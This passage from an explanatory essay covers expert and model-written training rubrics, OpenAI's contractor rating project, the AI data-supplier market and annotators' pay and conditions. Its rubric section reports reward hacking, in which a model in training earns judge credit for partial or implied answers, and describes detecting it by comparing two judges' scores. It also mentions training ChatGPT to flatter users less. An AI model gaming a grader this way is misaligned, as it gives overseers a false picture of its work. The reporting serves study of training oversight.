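Unaided models captured some of the general intent of medical rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria, according to *RubricRAG* (2026). In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that earlier automatic methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the correct values, so a criterion such as "states the company's debt" can't be used to catch a wrong figure.

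Experts' rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded a set of chemistry tasks because some of the criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision, and one set of finance rubrics listed many facts that the questions hadn't asked for. For creative writing, which has no single correct answer, neither human nor model criteria are clearly better. In *Writer-R1* (2026), criteria from a small model helped one writing model revise its work better than human-curated criteria did (0.864 against 0.838, scored by another model), but the human criteria worked best for a different writing model.

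### Keeping rubrics useful during training

Rubrics need maintenance because a model in training can learn to earn points without doing what the rubric's writers intended. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge had wrongly credited an answer. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, a judge might accept a letter that states the sum owed when the criterion also requires the date it was due. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something related but different.

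The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting such a criterion in two should help with either judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects exploitation by checking whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores grows. A constant bias in either judge would shift its scores but could not make the gap grow.

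But both judges apply the same rubric, so comparing them can't reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover, such as the loss of accuracy and concision in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Somebody has to notice the decline and add criteria for it. Meta included extra criteria in its project to discourage this kind of exploitation.

### Project Lily

Developers also still pay people to do the older job of rating answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what they think the user wants, then rates and critiques several replies. According to the instructions, replies should be helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users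 less and to stop describing itself in human terms.

When two contractors prefer different replies, their written summaries could help OpenAI see whether they understood the request differently. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's past chats, which gives contractors some of the background that annotators usually lack.

Showing contractors that background reduces users' privacy. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a model that removes personal details, but the company acknowledges that the model can miss some. The summary of past chats sometimes includes where a user may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

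Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. This fits its system card's account of preference labels, but it doesn't show that Anthropic runs a similar project or one of similar size.

### The market for experts

AI developers mostly hire experts through other companies. Scale AI was once among the largest of these suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Kourabi and Patel report that several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed much of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they valued most. Kourabi and Patel also estimate that Surge AI's revenue is now close to $1 billion a year. OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other developers, and is building its own team to reduce its reliance on suppliers.

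Mercor, another supplier, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or about $133 per contractor per day. At $45 an hour, $133 pays for about three hours' work, so many contractors probably work part-time or irregularly.

The work includes much more than rating answers. More than 30 workers describe it in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that appears to be a translation from English. Some write rubrics, and others check those rubrics or use them to grade answers. Some write ideal answers and spell out their reasoning step by step, in the style of a chatbot's chain of thought. Others write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail.

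In the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals pretends to work for a fictional company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produces a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts. A second team uses these documents to devise tasks that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. A judge model could apply the finished rubrics, but it might share the weaknesses the team is trying to find.

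### Pay and conditions

Top experts can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Many other workers earn far less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for waiting. The survey is small and the union campaigns for these workers, but it shows that the top rates are a misleading guide to pay across the industry.

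Even well-paid work can end suddenly. A writer whom ifeng calls Katya found a Mercor project through an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it within days. A later project paid $8 an hour less for nearly the same work and also required her to make the model fail. Nearly everyone interviewed said that demands rose while pay fell and time limits got shorter. Software monitored their computers, and one television writer switched it off and worked unpaid to seem fast enough.

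These conditions probably affect the data. Mercor cut one retail expert's time limit for a task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to change her prompts so that the chatbots couldn't answer them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work, and 87% regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A developer may therefore pay for expert judgement and receive rushed work or a chatbot's suggestions.

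### What the spending proves

Many of the strongest developers still buy human labels, even though they could replace each one with a model's for a hundredth of the price or less. Their choice is some evidence that human data helps, because they can test this in private experiments on their own models. They also stop buying data that no longer seems worthwhile, as Meta did with demonstrations in 2023, so habit alone doesn't explain why developers now pay for difficult tasks and detailed rubrics.

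Developers may still buy data that turns out to be useless. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million, and the developer sees a one-in-ten chance that it will produce an improvement worth $200 million. The expected benefit is $20 million, so buying is sensible even though the data will probably achieve nothing. Fear of falling behind adds to the incentive, because a company that doesn't buy may lose customers to a rival whose purchase succeeds. Demand can therefore grow whether or not the data works. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese developers as customers, but those developers could be responding to good results or copying their American competitors.

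It is also unclear which part of the human data that developers buy is useful. Lambert suggests that the advantage of human preference data may come from the prompts or from users' implicit feedback, not only from annotators' choices. Meta's gain of 6.7 points came from a training method that combined human examples with two specially trained models and extra criteria, so it doesn't show how much worse the result would have been if models had supplied the examples instead of people.

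Companies that sell human data have a financial interest in whether annotators are still needed. Scale AI's researchers wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Handshake AI, which also supplies experts to developers, produced *Rubricon*, which advises that experts should always review rubrics. This interest doesn't make the results wrong. Both papers describe ways to use less expert labour, and Scale AI published a table in which model-written rubrics did as well as doctors'. The general claims about expert guidance warrant more scepticism than the numbers.

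Lambert points out that no study has worked out the best balance of human and model feedback across all fields. A developer could test this in one field by training the same model twice, spending $1 million on expert-written rubrics the first time and $1 million on model-written rubrics and extra computing the second. Independent experts would then compare the two models' answers. The largest developers can easily afford this, and some have probably done something similar, but if they published the result, their rivals would learn what to buy.
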